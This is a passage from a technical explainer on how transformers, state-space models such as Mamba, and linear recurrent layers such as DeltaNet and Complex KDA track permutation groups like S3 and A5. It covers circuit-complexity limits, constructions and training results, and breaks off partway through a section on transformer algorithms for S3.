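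The argument also covers transition matrices that become diagonal after one shared change of basis. If A_k = W D_k W⁻¹ with the same W for every k, each W⁻¹ cancels with the W next to it when the matrices are multiplied, leaving a product of diagonal matrices between the outer W and W⁻¹. These transition matrices therefore commute with each other. The matrices for the swaps (1 2) and (2 3) don't commute, so no change of basis can make both diagonal.

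The unrolled formula also shows that a single layer doesn't capture the order of the tokens that follow an earlier token, which matters when composing permutations. In S4, a token's contribution to the state depends only on what the token was and how long ago it came. In Mamba, it also depends on which tokens have come since, but not on their order. Stacking layers with nonlinear functions between them can recover some of this information, but a model with a fixed number of layers still has constant depth because each layer does.

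The proof assumes that the unrolled sum equals the state from the step-by-step recurrence. Rounding can make the two differ slightly, but Merrill and colleagues assume that the error is negligible. In *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) proved that Mamba has the same limit even at higher precision, with numbers whose length in bits grows polynomially with n.

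The linear update does not by itself impose this limit. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) notes that some linear recurrent models with richer transition matrices can solve NC1-complete problems. It also proves that log-depth circuits with arithmetic gates can simulate every linear recurrent network, so these models remain highly parallel.

### The earlier claim that SSMs can imitate recurrent networks

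The result appears to contradict a claim made three years earlier by Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2021). In *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers*, they argued that replacing a nonlinear recurrence with a linear one loses no modelling power, and proposed applying the nonlinear functions between layers instead of at every time step.

Their argument uses Picard iteration, a standard method for solving differential equations. It starts with a guess for the entire solution, puts the guess into the right-hand side of the equation, and integrates to get a better guess. Each linear layer performs one round of this. Their lemma says that "(infinitely) deep" stacks of these layers can approximate any equation from a broad class of nonlinear differential equations. In their view, this class also describes the dynamics of popular RNNs.

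A version for permutations shows why the word "infinitely" matters. Suppose every position starts with the guess that the running product is the identity, e. In each round, every position takes its left neighbour's latest guess and multiplies it by its own permutation. After one round, each position holds its own permutation, and after k rounds it holds the product of the last k permutations, ending with its own. The guesses are therefore certain to be right only for the first k positions, so a list of 100 permutations takes 100 rounds.

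The two results are compatible because Gu and colleagues let the number of layers grow without limit, while Merrill and colleagues keep it fixed. Real models have a fixed number of layers, unless they reuse them. *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (2025) tested both kinds of model on S5, using Mamba2, a successor of Mamba. The ordinary model needed more layers as the lists got longer. A version that repeatedly feeds its output back through the same layers could solve lists of up to 128 elements by running more repetitions at test time.

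### Three groups of 60 elements

Merrill and colleagues also trained models on the three 60-element groups described earlier: Z60 (addition modulo 60), A4×Z5 (the product of A4 with addition modulo 5) and A5. For each group, they used progressively longer lists, always including all 3,600 lists of two elements. At each length, they looked for the fewest layers that a transformer, S4 and Mamba each needed to score above 90% on lists held out from training.

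The score was full-sequence accuracy, which counts a list as correct only if every running product in it is right. This is strict enough that a model getting each product right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would only just pass at length 100.

A simple RNN and IDS4, a modified S4 whose full transition matrix depends on the input token, needed only one layer at every list length for all three groups. For the two groups in which order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists grew.

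Transformers and Mamba needed more layers for longer lists on both A5 and A4×Z5, though with the same number of layers they did at least as well on A4×Z5 as on A5. The theorem gives a reason to expect this growth on A5, but not on A4×Z5, whose word problem is in TC0 because the group is solvable. The experiment therefore doesn't show that circuit complexity caused the growth on A5, since whatever made A4×Z5 difficult could also have made A5 difficult at these lengths.

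Merrill and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the A4×Z5 result. The models may be unable to express a constant-depth solution, since TC0 is only an upper limit on what they can compute. Or some choice of weights may give such a solution but be hard to find through training.

The first explanation has strong support for Mamba. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) proved in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* that Mamba cannot compute parity for inputs of arbitrary length if its numbers have a fixed number of fractional bits. On a long run of identical inputs, each coordinate of the state repeats the same update, h → ah + b, where a ≥ 0 because Mamba's diagonal entries are never negative. The coordinate either approaches a limit or keeps growing in one direction, and a later normalization step removes the growth. The output therefore settles, while the parity of a run of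 swaps keeps alternating.

The same limit applies to all counting modulo a fixed number. Sarrof and colleagues proved that SSMs with non-negative diagonal entries can handle exactly the finite-automaton tasks that need no such counting. Repeatedly multiplying by any group element other than the identity e cycles through a fixed number of products, so tracking even the smallest non-trivial group requires counting modulo that number. At fixed precision, Mamba therefore cannot track A4×Z5 at every sequence length, however many layers it has.

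But the same theorem also rules out Z60, so it poorly explains why the experiment's reported growth in depth was for groups in which order matters. At moderate lengths, Mamba can get around the theorem on Z60 by keeping a running total. The sum of 100 numbers below 60 is at most 5,900, which an ordinary 32-bit number stores exactly, and later parts of the network only have to find the remainder after dividing by 60. A total is not enough for A4×Z5, because the order of the elements matters there.

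The limit on parity also depends on the type of arithmetic used. According to *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026), the limit holds for diagonal SSMs with non-negative entries in floating-point arithmetic, but the same models can count modulo any even number if they use unsigned integers.

### Is the state an illusion?

Merrill and colleagues call the state of S4 and Mamba an illusion. Their theorem implies that, on the hardest state-tracking problems, a recurrent state does not let either model exceed the limit that applies to transformers. This result depends on the same conditions as the transformer limit.

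The word is too strong if taken literally, because Mamba does keep an exact state on some tasks, including the memory cell that the first section used as an example of irreversible updates. In the flip-flop task, a model reads instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or recall the last one written. Sarrof and colleagues solve it with two SSM layers. The first stores the latest instruction, and the second multiplies its old state by 0 to replace it with a new bit or by 1 to keep it. This works at every length with fixed precision. Transformers tend to make mistakes on flip-flop sequences unlike those in their training data, so the two architectures can be good at different things even though both are in TC0.

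As with transformers, the theorem does not show that these models fail at any particular length. A single S4 layer could store a list of up to ten elements of A5 by shifting each token into a new slot of its state, and a lookup table could then give the product. The table would be impractical, with about 6 × 10^17 rows, but this construction shows that the theorem sets no minimum depth at length 10. The same holds at length 100 or 1,000, although a model of realistic size may well need more than one layer at those lengths.

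The recurrence seems to help on lists of limited length. In the experiment on A4×Z5 and A5, the transformer needed at least as many layers as S4 or Mamba at each length, and often more. Merrill and colleagues describe this advantage of S4 and Mamba as better approximate state tracking.

Approximate tracking is also limited. He and colleagues' average-case result covers every constant-depth threshold circuit, so it applies to S4 and Mamba too. Under its assumptions, both models' accuracy on long random A5 lists must also fall to chance.

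### What k diagonal layers can track

*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* establishes which solvable groups a diagonal SSM with complex, input-dependent entries can track and how many layers it needs, neither of which follows from the SSM being in TC0. At finite precision, k layers can track a group exactly when the group has a chain of k subgroups below it, ending in {e}, in which each is normal in the one before and every quotient is abelian. One layer can therefore track exactly the abelian groups. The proof doesn't rely on TC0 ≠ NC1 or any other conjecture.

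Applied to the groups in this section and the earlier ones, the theorem gives these minimum depths:

| Group | Chain with abelian quotients | Diagonal layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Z60 | Z60 ⊃ {e} | 1 |
| S3 | S3 ⊃ rotations ⊃ {e} | 2 |
| A4 | A4 ⊃ V ⊃ {e} | 2 |
| A4×Z5 | A4×Z5 ⊃ V ⊃ {e} | 2 |
| S4 | S4 ⊃ A4 ⊃ V ⊃ {e} | 3 |
| A5, S5 | none | no number is enough |

*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) describes an earlier result showing that complex diagonal SSMs can track every solvable group if they have enough layers. The new theorem gives the exact number of layers needed and proves that these models cannot track non-solvable groups.

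Diagonal matrices commute, but that alone doesn't prove the one-layer case, because each update also adds a vector and the combined updates need not commute. For example, doubling a number and then adding one gives a different result from adding one and then doubling. The proof has to show that the added vectors don't let a single layer overcome the limit.

The argument concerns one coordinate of the state, which an input updates by h → λh + b, with λ and b complex. Suppose |λ| < 1 for some input x. Repeating x pulls the coordinate towards a fixed point, whatever its value was before. Some number of copies of x multiplies to the identity e, so inserting a long run of x's after every element of a list leaves the correct answer unchanged if the run's length is a multiple of that number. The coordinate would then hold the same value after every run, so a model that answers correctly must be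 able to do so without it. If |λ| > 1, or if the update only shifts the coordinate by a fixed amount, repeating x drives the coordinate to the largest value that the number format allows, and a similar argument applies.

The only useful updates left are rotations of the complex plane, with |λ| = 1. If these rotations have different centres, combining them can push a coordinate out of range. For example, a quarter-turn about 0 sends h to ih, and a quarter-turn back about 1 then gives h + 1 + i. Repeating the pair moves the coordinate further until it leaves the range of the number format. All the rotations of a coordinate must therefore share a centre, and rotations about the same centre commute, so a single layer can keep only information that doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. Every finite abelian group can be tracked this way, because it is a product of cyclic groups and a layer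 can use one rotating coordinate for each cyclic group.

With more layers, the first layer's state can control how the second layer's state rotates, so two layers can run the two S3 counters from the first section. The first layer stores the parity as a sign, 1 or −1, and the second stores the number of rotations as a point on a circle, in steps of 120°. On the four swaps of the cups example, the pair of states goes through (−1, 0°), (1, 240°), (−1, 240°) and (1, 120°). The last pair represents the correct product, (1 2 3).

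The proof removes the layers one at a time to show that k layers can do no more than this. The elements compatible with the same first-layer states as e form a subgroup. Because the first layer's rotations commute, this subgroup is normal and the quotient by it is abelian. The other k − 1 layers have to track the subgroup, so the same argument applies to them. A5 has no abelian quotient with more than one element, so the subgroup is all of A5, and neither the first layer nor any later one reduces the problem.

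Mamba falls well short of this maximum because its entries are real numbers between 0 and 1, which cannot rotate the state. S4 can have complex entries, but it applies the same rotation for every token.

### Where training falls short

By this theorem, a model with two complex diagonal layers can express state tracking on A4×Z5. The same study tested whether training finds such solutions, using one- and two-layer models on nine groups. Besides Mamba and an RNN, it included Negative Mamba, whose entries range from −1 to 1, and AUSSM, whose complex entries all have absolute value 1 and depend on the input. It also included a simplified AUSSM without the parts the theory doesn't require.

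Training started with lists of two elements and increased to 60, and the test lists had up to 1,000. The table gives the longest test length, from 100 upwards, at which accuracy stayed above 90%. In each cell, the first figure is for one layer and the second is for two. A dash means the model did not reach length 100.

| Group | Mamba | Negative Mamba | Simplified AUSSM | AUSSM | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
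| Z2 (parity) | – / – | 1000 / 1000 | 160 / 1000 | 1000 / 200 | 1000 / 1000 |
| Z6 | – / – | – / – | 240 / 240 | 940 / 100 | 1000 / 1000 |
| Z24 | – / – | – / – | 240 / 300 | 260 / 160 | 1000 / 1000 |
| Z60 | – / – | – / – | 300 / 260 | 240 / – | – / – |
| Z2×Z4 | – / – | – / 360 | 140 / 160 | 200 / – | 1000 / 1000 |
| Z3×Z6 | – / – | – / – | 500 / 260 | 200 / 200 | – / – |
| S3 | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – | 1000 / 1000 |
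| A4 | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – | 1000 / 1000 |
| A5 | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |

The one-layer results mostly match the theory. Mamba fails on every group, Negative Mamba learns only parity, and both versions of AUSSM learn all six abelian groups but neither S3 nor A4. An exact solution would work at every length, but most of the models that learn a group drop below 90% accuracy when sequences reach somewhere between 140 and 500 elements.

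A second layer should let AUSSM track S3 and A4, but neither version learned to do so. The researchers tried several state sizes, learning rates and schedules, and reported the best of three random seeds. AUSSM also did worse with two layers than with one on several abelian groups. This supports Merrill and colleagues' second explanation, that a solution exists but training doesn't find it.

The extra layer did help in one case. Negative Mamba can only flip signs, so each layer can count modulo 2. Two layers together can count modulo 4 like a two-digit binary number, with the second digit flipping whenever the first carries. The two-layer model learned Z2×Z4 up to length 360, so training can sometimes find a solution in which one layer controls another.

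A dash means that a model failed to reach length 100 after training on at most 60 elements. The model may still have done well on the lengths it trained on. The RNN has dashes for A5, although a one-layer RNN can express the task and Merrill and colleagues' one-layer RNN learned it. Merrill and colleagues used an easier test, in which the lists were the same length as those in training.

To see why S3 was so difficult, the researchers also started AUSSM with weights close to the exact two-layer solution. Training then succeeded, and the model handled lists at least four times as long as those in training. Training can therefore reach the solution from nearby weights, but from an ordinary random start it did not get close enough.

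## Linear recurrent models that can compose permutations

S4 and Mamba stay in TC0 because of the transition matrices they use. A linear layer whose matrices can rearrange the entries of the state can track S5 on its own, as the one-layer IDS4 did with full, input-dependent matrices. But full matrices require a lot of computation. With a state of 128 entries, the layer computes 16,384 matrix entries for each token, and multiplying two such matrices takes about two million multiplications. Most of the designs below use matrices that require less computation but can still permute the state's entries.

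### From flipping a sign to swapping two entries

To track parity, the state has to alternate when the same swap repeats. A single number can do this if every odd permutation multiplies it by −1 and every even one by 1. For a larger matrix, the eigenvalues matter, which are the factors by which it scales vectors that it doesn't turn. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended Sarrof and colleagues' parity result to non-diagonal matrices in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. They showed that, at finite precision, a linear recurrent model can compute parity at every length only if some transition matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real.

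Replacing each diagonal entry s in Mamba's transition matrix with 2s − 1 extends the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], as in the Negative Mamba of the previous section. Grazzi and colleagues found that this change raised Mamba's accuracy on parity from chance to perfect for sequences of up to 256 inputs, after training on at most 40. But a diagonal matrix still can't swap two entries of the state.

DeltaNet, another linear recurrent layer, uses the matrix

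A = I − β k kᵀ

where the layer computes the number β and the vector k, of length 1, from the token. The design comes from associative memory. The state stores values under keys, and each token moves the value stored under k towards a new one, with β = 1 replacing it completely. The matrix multiplies the part of the state that lies along k by 1 − β and leaves everything at right angles to k alone. In the original DeltaNet, β lies between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative. Grazzi and colleagues double it. At β = 2, the matrix reflects the state, as a mirror at right angles to k would.

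Such a reflection can be a swap. To exchange entries i and j, take k = (e_i − e_j)/√2, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For positions 1 and 2 of three, k is (1, −1, 0)/√2, and a state (a, b, c) becomes

(a, b, c) − (a − b)(1, −1, 0) = (b, a, c)

If cups A, B and C are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the state starts as (1, 2, 3). The swap (1 2) changes it to (2, 1, 3). The swap (2 3), with k = (0, 1, −1)/√2, then changes it to (2, 3, 1), or BCA, as in the table in the first section. With β = 1, the first swap would instead give (1.5, 1.5, 3), which makes cups A and B indistinguishable, and no later step could separate them.

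A single DeltaNet layer with the extended range can therefore track any number of objects, provided that each token makes at most one swap. For five objects, this restricted task is still NC1-complete, because any permutation of five objects takes at most four swaps, and so a list of S5 elements can be rewritten as a list of swaps at most four times as long. One layer can thus express a problem that no fixed stack of Mamba layers can solve at every length unless TC0 = NC1.

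Grazzi and colleagues tested this on S5, mostly training on lists of 32 tokens and measuring full-sequence accuracy. When the inputs were only swaps and the identity, one extended DeltaNet layer learned the task fully, while five layers with the original range got only slightly past the training length. Adding permutations that move three objects made every model worse, although five extended layers still generalized well. With all 120 permutations as inputs, every model's accuracy fell to zero before length 30, which is shorter than the training lists. When each permutation used four tokens, the five-layer extended model did very well up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. Mamba did poorly in all four versions of the task, with or without negative eigenvalues.

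### Several reflections per token

A single reflection cannot produce the rotation (1 2 3). DeltaNet's matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. When the same token repeats, the state's component along each eigenvector fades, stays the same or keeps changing sign. The state can therefore only settle or alternate between two values, but repeating (1 2 3) must cycle it through three. Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting modulo 3 requires non-real eigenvalues, either in a single matrix or, in later layers, in a product of several matrices.

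A product of two reflections can have such eigenvalues. In the cups example, (1 2) followed by (2 3) is the rotation (1 3 2). A permutation that moves m objects takes at most m − 1 swaps, so a permutation of n objects takes up to n − 1. A layer that applies n − 1 reflections for each token can track every permutation group on n objects.

Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, built this layer. Its matrix is a product of several DeltaNet matrices, each with its own β and k:

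A = (I − β₁ k₁ k₁ᵀ)(I − β₂ k₂ k₂ᵀ) …

The keys have to differ, because two factors with the same k multiply to give a single factor of the same form. No factor can increase the state's norm, so their product can't either. This keeps the recurrence stable on long lists. The layer can skip a factor by setting its β to 0.

Siems and colleagues trained one-layer models on lists of up to 128 permutations and tested them on up to 512. For reliable results beyond length 128, the models needed two reflections per token on S3 and four on S5, as the swap construction predicts. They extrapolated well with only two on S4 and A5, although building an element from swaps can take three swaps in S4 and four in A5. With eigenvalues restricted to [0, 1], the models failed even at the training length, however many factors they had.

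S4 and A5 need fewer reflections because both are groups of rotations in three-dimensional space. The 24 rotations of a cube permute its four long diagonals in every possible way, so they form S4, and the 60 rotations of a dodecahedron form A5. Reflecting in two mirrors that meet at angle θ produces a rotation by 2θ, and every rotation in space can be produced this way. A layer can therefore store the A5 state as one of 60 points in space instead of an arrangement of five objects.

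Siems and colleagues found this solution in a model trained on S4. In one head (one of several recurrences that a layer runs in parallel), both values of β were close to 2 for all 24 permutations. Three directions accounted for more than 95% of the variance in that head's keys, as expected if the head worked in three dimensions.

Solvability determines what diagonal models can track, but not how many reflections a group needs. Two reflections per token are enough for both S4, which is solvable, and A5, which is not.

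Adding layers helped less than adding reflections. Siems and colleagues proved that two DeltaNet layers can track S3. The first layer keeps separate parities for the rotations and the swaps seen so far, and the second uses them to choose a reflection for each token. In training, however, DeltaNet needed three layers to learn S3 and didn't learn S4 even with five.

### RWKV-7 and PD-SSM

RWKV-7, a recurrent architecture for language models, uses the matrix

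A = D − k (v ⊙ k)ᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The diagonal matrix D, with entries between 0 and 1, lets each coordinate fade at its own rate, and v gives each coordinate its own strength of erasure, between 0 and 2. If D is the identity and every entry of v is 2, this is DeltaNet's reflection, so one layer can track parity or apply one swap per token. The extra freedom doesn't help with rotations. According to *Complex KDA*, all the eigenvalues are still real, so a single layer can't track S3 at fixed precision when rotations are among the inputs. Four layers are enough for any finite group.

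In *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, Terzić and colleagues introduced PD-SSM, whose transition matrix is A = PD. D is diagonal with complex entries, and each column of P has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If D is the identity, P moves entry j of the state to the row that holds the 1 in column j. Permutation matrices have this form, so one layer with five state entries can track S5. Two columns of P can also have their 1 in the same row, which merges two automaton states into one. The layer can therefore simulate any finite automaton, including one with irreversible updates, using one entry per automaton state.

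Training is difficult because choosing the row for each 1 is all-or-nothing, which gives no useful gradient. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *M²RNN* that PD-SSM uses straight-through estimators, which make the all-or-nothing choice when computing the output but use the gradient of a smooth approximation when updating the weights.

### Complex KDA

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a layer in several recent language models, multiplies DeltaNet's matrix by a diagonal gate:

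A = (I − β k kᵀ) Diag(α)

In standard KDA, the gate's entries are never negative, and each one sets how quickly a coordinate fades. Complex KDA lets the entries range from −1 to 1 and lets β go up to 2. A gate with entries −1 and 1 is a reflection, so the transition matrix can combine two reflections with only one DeltaNet update. For k = (cos θ, sin θ) and β = 2, the result is a rotation by 2θ. With θ = 60°, three repetitions return the state to its starting point, as (1 2 3) requires. The swaps can be plain reflections in the same plane. These rotations and reflections make up the six symmetries of a triangle, so two numbers can hold the whole S3 state.

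Both extensions are necessary for rotations, because every eigenvalue is real without a negative gate entry or with β at most 1. Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet with a single gate value for the whole state, can't gain rotations this way because its gate only rescales the result.

*Complex KDA* proves that one such layer can track every finite group of rotations in three-dimensional space, including S3, S4 and A5. Except for the identity and half-turns, the layer can only perform rotations whose axis has a zero coordinate. A cube can be oriented so that all its rotations qualify, but a dodecahedron, whose rotation group is A5, cannot. For A5, the proof therefore uses four dimensions and lets several hidden states represent the same group element.

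One Complex KDA layer can't track S5, however many heads it has, if its matrices never lengthen the state and each head reaches only finitely many states. The proof uses the fact that each Complex KDA matrix can sustain a rotation in at most one plane. For two 5-cycles, such as (1 2 3 4 5) and (1 3 4 5 2), it constructs matrix products that either leave a head's state unchanged or rotate it in one plane. The commutator of two such products gives the identity when repeated ten times. But the commutator of these 5-cycles is the three-object rotation (1 4 2), and repeating that ten times gives (1 4 2) rather than the identity, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out DeltaProduct with three or fewer reflections, so under these conditions four is the minimum number of reflections that lets one layer track S5.

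Three Complex KDA layers can track any finite group. The first counts positions modulo a fixed number. The second collects a block of tokens and breaks their product into simple steps, and the third applies one step per token while the next block arrives. For S5, blocks of four tokens would be enough, since their product takes at most four swaps. The output stage accounts for the steps not yet applied and the tokens in the unfinished block. DeltaNet needs a fourth layer because it needs two layers to count positions.

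The table shows how many layers are known to be enough when any group element can be an input token. The PD-SSM row follows from the construction above, and the other rows come from the comparison in *Complex KDA*.

| Design | Parity | S3 | S4 and A5 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet with β up to 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DeltaProduct, 2 reflections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeltaProduct, 4 reflections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
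| RWKV-7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| PD-SSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complex KDA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Training again falls short of what the layer can express. After training on lists of up to 32 elements, one-layer Complex KDA extrapolated well on S3 and S4, though its accuracy on S4 declined at long lengths. With only one of the two ranges extended, scaled accuracy on long S3 lists was about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that tracks only parity would score exactly 0.2, because parity leaves three possible permutations and it would guess correctly a third of the time. Ordinary training failed on A5. A smaller model that started near the four-dimensional construction did learn A5 and handled longer lists, but its architecture and training schedule also differed, so the starting weights may not fully explain its success.

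### Why these models still train in parallel

Each update of a linear layer has the form h → Ah + b. Two updates in a row make another of the same form:

A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

A computer can therefore combine neighbouring updates before computing the state they act on. An associative scan uses the same pairwise tree that puts the word problem in NC1 to compute every running product in about log₂ n rounds. A constant-depth circuit could replace the tree for diagonal matrices, but not for matrices that can permute five objects, unless TC0 = NC1. Linear models with these richer matrices are more expressive and still run in logarithmic depth.

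The products of these matrices also have to remain easy to store and multiply. Products of PD-SSM matrices do, since each column still has at most one non-zero entry. A product of m DeltaNet matrices is the identity plus a matrix of rank up to m, so it takes more memory to store as m grows. Implementations usually cut the list into chunks, process each chunk with a few large matrix multiplications, and pass the state from one chunk to the next.

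DeltaProduct reuses DeltaNet's code by treating the reflections for one token as consecutive DeltaNet steps, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of reflections. Complex KDA trains at 96–97% of KDA's speed, but it isn't clearly faster than DeltaProduct, whose version with two reflections ran at a competitive speed in the same tests.

### Adding a nonlinearity

M²RNN brings back the nonlinear step of classical recurrent networks, with a state H that is a matrix rather than a vector:

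Z = tanh(HW + k vᵀ)

new H = f H + (1 − f) Z

Here tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1, W is a fixed weight matrix, and f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. Two tanh steps can't be combined into one step of the same form, so the scan no longer works and the layer has to process tokens one at a time.

Mishra and colleagues compared M²RNN with linear models on S3, training at length 128 and testing up to 512. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues didn't learn the task. Gated DeltaProduct with two reflections was nearly perfect up to length 256 but then got worse. M²RNN and the GRU, an older nonlinear network, stayed at 99.5% or above throughout. Gated DeltaProduct can express an exact solution, so its decline comes from the learned weights. If β ends up slightly below 2, for example, each reflection shrinks part of the state a little, and these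 errors build up, as a later section discusses. S3 is solvable, so the test shows that the nonlinear networks generalize better to long lists, but it can't show whether they have power beyond TC0.

In hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet, replacing a single recurrent layer with the slower M²RNN layer gave accuracy gains comparable to those from replacing all of them. Training speed stayed within 6% of the original hybrid's.

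Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, found a nonlinear update that does work with a scan. Their layer is based on the Kalman filter, which maintains an estimate of a hidden quantity together with its precision, a measure of confidence. The precision λ follows

new λ = λ / (a² + pλ) + φ

where a sets how fast old information fades, p is the uncertainty added at each step, and φ is the confidence in the new token. This is a Möbius map, a ratio of two linear functions of λ. Composing two Möbius maps gives another, whose coefficients come from multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, so one scan can compute every precision. Once these are known, the update of the estimate is linear, and a second scan computes it.

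Shaj and colleagues report that one or two of these layers solve the A5 task, while Mamba-like models and transformers need more layers as the lists grow. They take this as evidence that the layer goes beyond TC0. However, the layer can't solve the task exactly for every length at finite numerical precision. Each update multiplies the old estimate by a factor that is never negative, and the estimate's precision moves steadily towards a limit when the same token repeats. The output therefore settles on a long run of identical inputs, as Mamba's does. But A5 contains elements such as (1 2)(3 4), which give the identity when applied twice, so the running product must keep alternating when such an element repeats. The nonlinearity may still help at the lengths tested, but it doesn't replace a negative eigenvalue.

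### Costs and benefits at scale

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer, with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues. They also reduced the number of heads slightly to keep the models comparable in size. In early benchmarks, this hybrid trained at least as fast as Olmo 3. It reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35% fewer.

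It is not clear that state tracking caused these savings. The new layers differ from attention in many other ways, and changing only the range of the eigenvalues has had much smaller effects in experiments. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, Complex KDA averaged 54.06% on a set of language benchmarks, and ordinary KDA averaged 54.09%. Grazzi and colleagues found slightly worse validation perplexity (a measure of prediction error) with the extended range, although DeltaNet improved on code and mathematics. Merrill and colleagues theorize that a more expressive model learns more from each token because it can learn more of the small tasks contained in ordinary text, but they present this as a hypothesis for future work.

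The main drawback of relying on recurrence is weaker recall. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values, and a list of m bits has 2^m possible contents. Once m exceeds b, some different lists leave the model in the same state, so it can't correctly answer every question about their entries. Attention avoids this by keeping vectors for every earlier token, which takes much more memory. At 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer of this size stores 512 MiB, compared with about 1 MiB for a Gated DeltaNet layer.

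Merrill and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off by training small models on short programs. When the programs swapped the values of five variables, the recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect, while the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of swaps grew. Without negative eigenvalues, the recurrent model was right only 22% of the time after 128 updates, close to the 20% expected from guessing. On looking up one bit in a list, the transformer and the hybrid did well, but the recurrent model's accuracy fell to 68% with 128 bits, compared with 50% for guessing.

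A third task combined the two, with swaps determining which bit to look up. Only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues remained essentially perfect. The hybrid without them fell to 57% at the hardest setting, though it could still recall single bits perfectly.

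## Algorithms a transformer could use

Let a_t be the permutation at position t, and let s_t = a_1 … a_t be the running product. Let h(t, l) be the group element that the activation at position t represents after layer l, with h(t, 0) = a_t. An algorithm is a rule for computing h(t, l) at every position and layer, and it succeeds if the activation at every position t represents s_t by the final layer. Li and colleagues describe four such algorithms.

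### One permutation per layer

The most direct rule follows the cups one move at a time. Position 1 holds its state from the start, since s_1 = a_1. In layer l, position l + 1 multiplies the state at position l by its own permutation:

h(l + 1, l) = h(l, l − 1) a_(l+1) = s_(l+1)

In the sequential algorithm, each layer computes the running product at one more position and leaves the other positions unchanged. After three layers, the first four positions hold their running products and the rest still hold their inputs, so a list of 100 permutations takes 99 layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limit on transformers whenever each new state has to be computed from the previous one.

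Taking several steps in each layer reduces the depth but can make the network enormous. Liu and colleagues consider layers that each perform about √n steps, so a list of 100 would need ten layers of ten steps. Unless the layer exploits the structure of the group, it has to distinguish every possible block of ten inputs, and S5 has 120^10 of these, or about 6 × 10^20.

### The associative scan

Later positions don't have to wait for the states before them. They can compose the inputs nearest to them first and bring in the earlier ones afterwards:

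h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) h(t, l − 1)

In layer 1, each position combines its own permutation with its left neighbour's. In layer 2, it combines the resulting product with the one held two positions back, and in layer 3 with the one held four positions back. Positions before the start of the list count as the identity, e. The number of inputs covered doubles with each layer, so after layer l, position t holds the product of the last 2^l inputs, or of the whole list so far if t is at most 2^l.

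Here is the scan on eight permutations, starting with the four swaps from the cups example:

| Position | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 2) | (1 2) | (1 2) | (1 2) |
| 2 | (2 3) | (1 3 2) | (1 3 2) | (1 3 2) |
| 3 | (1 2) | (1 2 3) | (1 3) | (1 3) |
| 4 | (2 3) | (1 3 2) | (1 2 3) | (1 2 3) |
| 5 | (1 2 3) | (1 2) | (2 3) | (1 3 2) |
| 6 | (1 3) | (1 2) | (1 3) | (2 3) |
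| 7 | (1 3 2) | (1 2) | e | (1 3) |
| 8 | (1 2) | (1 3) | (1 2 3) | (1 3 2) |

After layer 2, position 5 holds (2 3), the product of inputs 2 to 5. This is not yet the state because it leaves out input 1. In layer 3, position 5 reads (1 2) from position 1 and computes the state, (1 2)(2 3) = (1 3 2). In the same layer, position 8 combines the product of the first four inputs with that of the last four. The first two positions hold the correct state after one layer, the first four after two, and all eight after three.

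The scan relies only on associativity, so it works just as well for S5. Hillis and Steele described it as a parallel algorithm in 1986, and Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 how a transformer can run it in ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers (log₂ n rounded up). In layer l, one attention head attends to the current position and a second attends to the position 2^(l−1) places back. The network encodes each position as an angle on a circle, so looking back a fixed distance means turning by a fixed angle. The MLP then composes the two permutations the heads fetched. A permutation of five objects is a list of five destinations, so the vector at each position needs only 12 numbers to hold two such lists and the angle's two coordinates.

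*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) points out that this network, unlike standard transformers, needs special position encodings and different weights for each list length. It also lacks residual connections, which normally add a layer's input to its output. The paper's own construction has residual connections and doesn't need the special encodings, but it takes 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers.

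The rounds of a scan are similar enough that one layer can perform them all. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that a single transformer layer can compose elements of any finite group if the network repeats it enough times. According to the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026), ⌈log₂ n⌉ repetitions are enough for a list of n elements, though the layer's width must grow logarithmically with n.

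### A constant number of layers for S3

For S3, a transformer can replace the rounds of composition with the two counters from the first section, one for parity and one for signed rotations. An odd input is again the swap (1 2) followed by zero, one or two rotations (1 2 3), and an even input is the rotations alone. The signs come from moving all the swaps to the end of the list, because a rotation changes direction when a swap moves past it, as in (1 2)(1 2 3) = (1 3 2)(1 2). Each rotation therefore changes direction once for every odd input up to and including its own position.

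On the same eight permutations, this gives:

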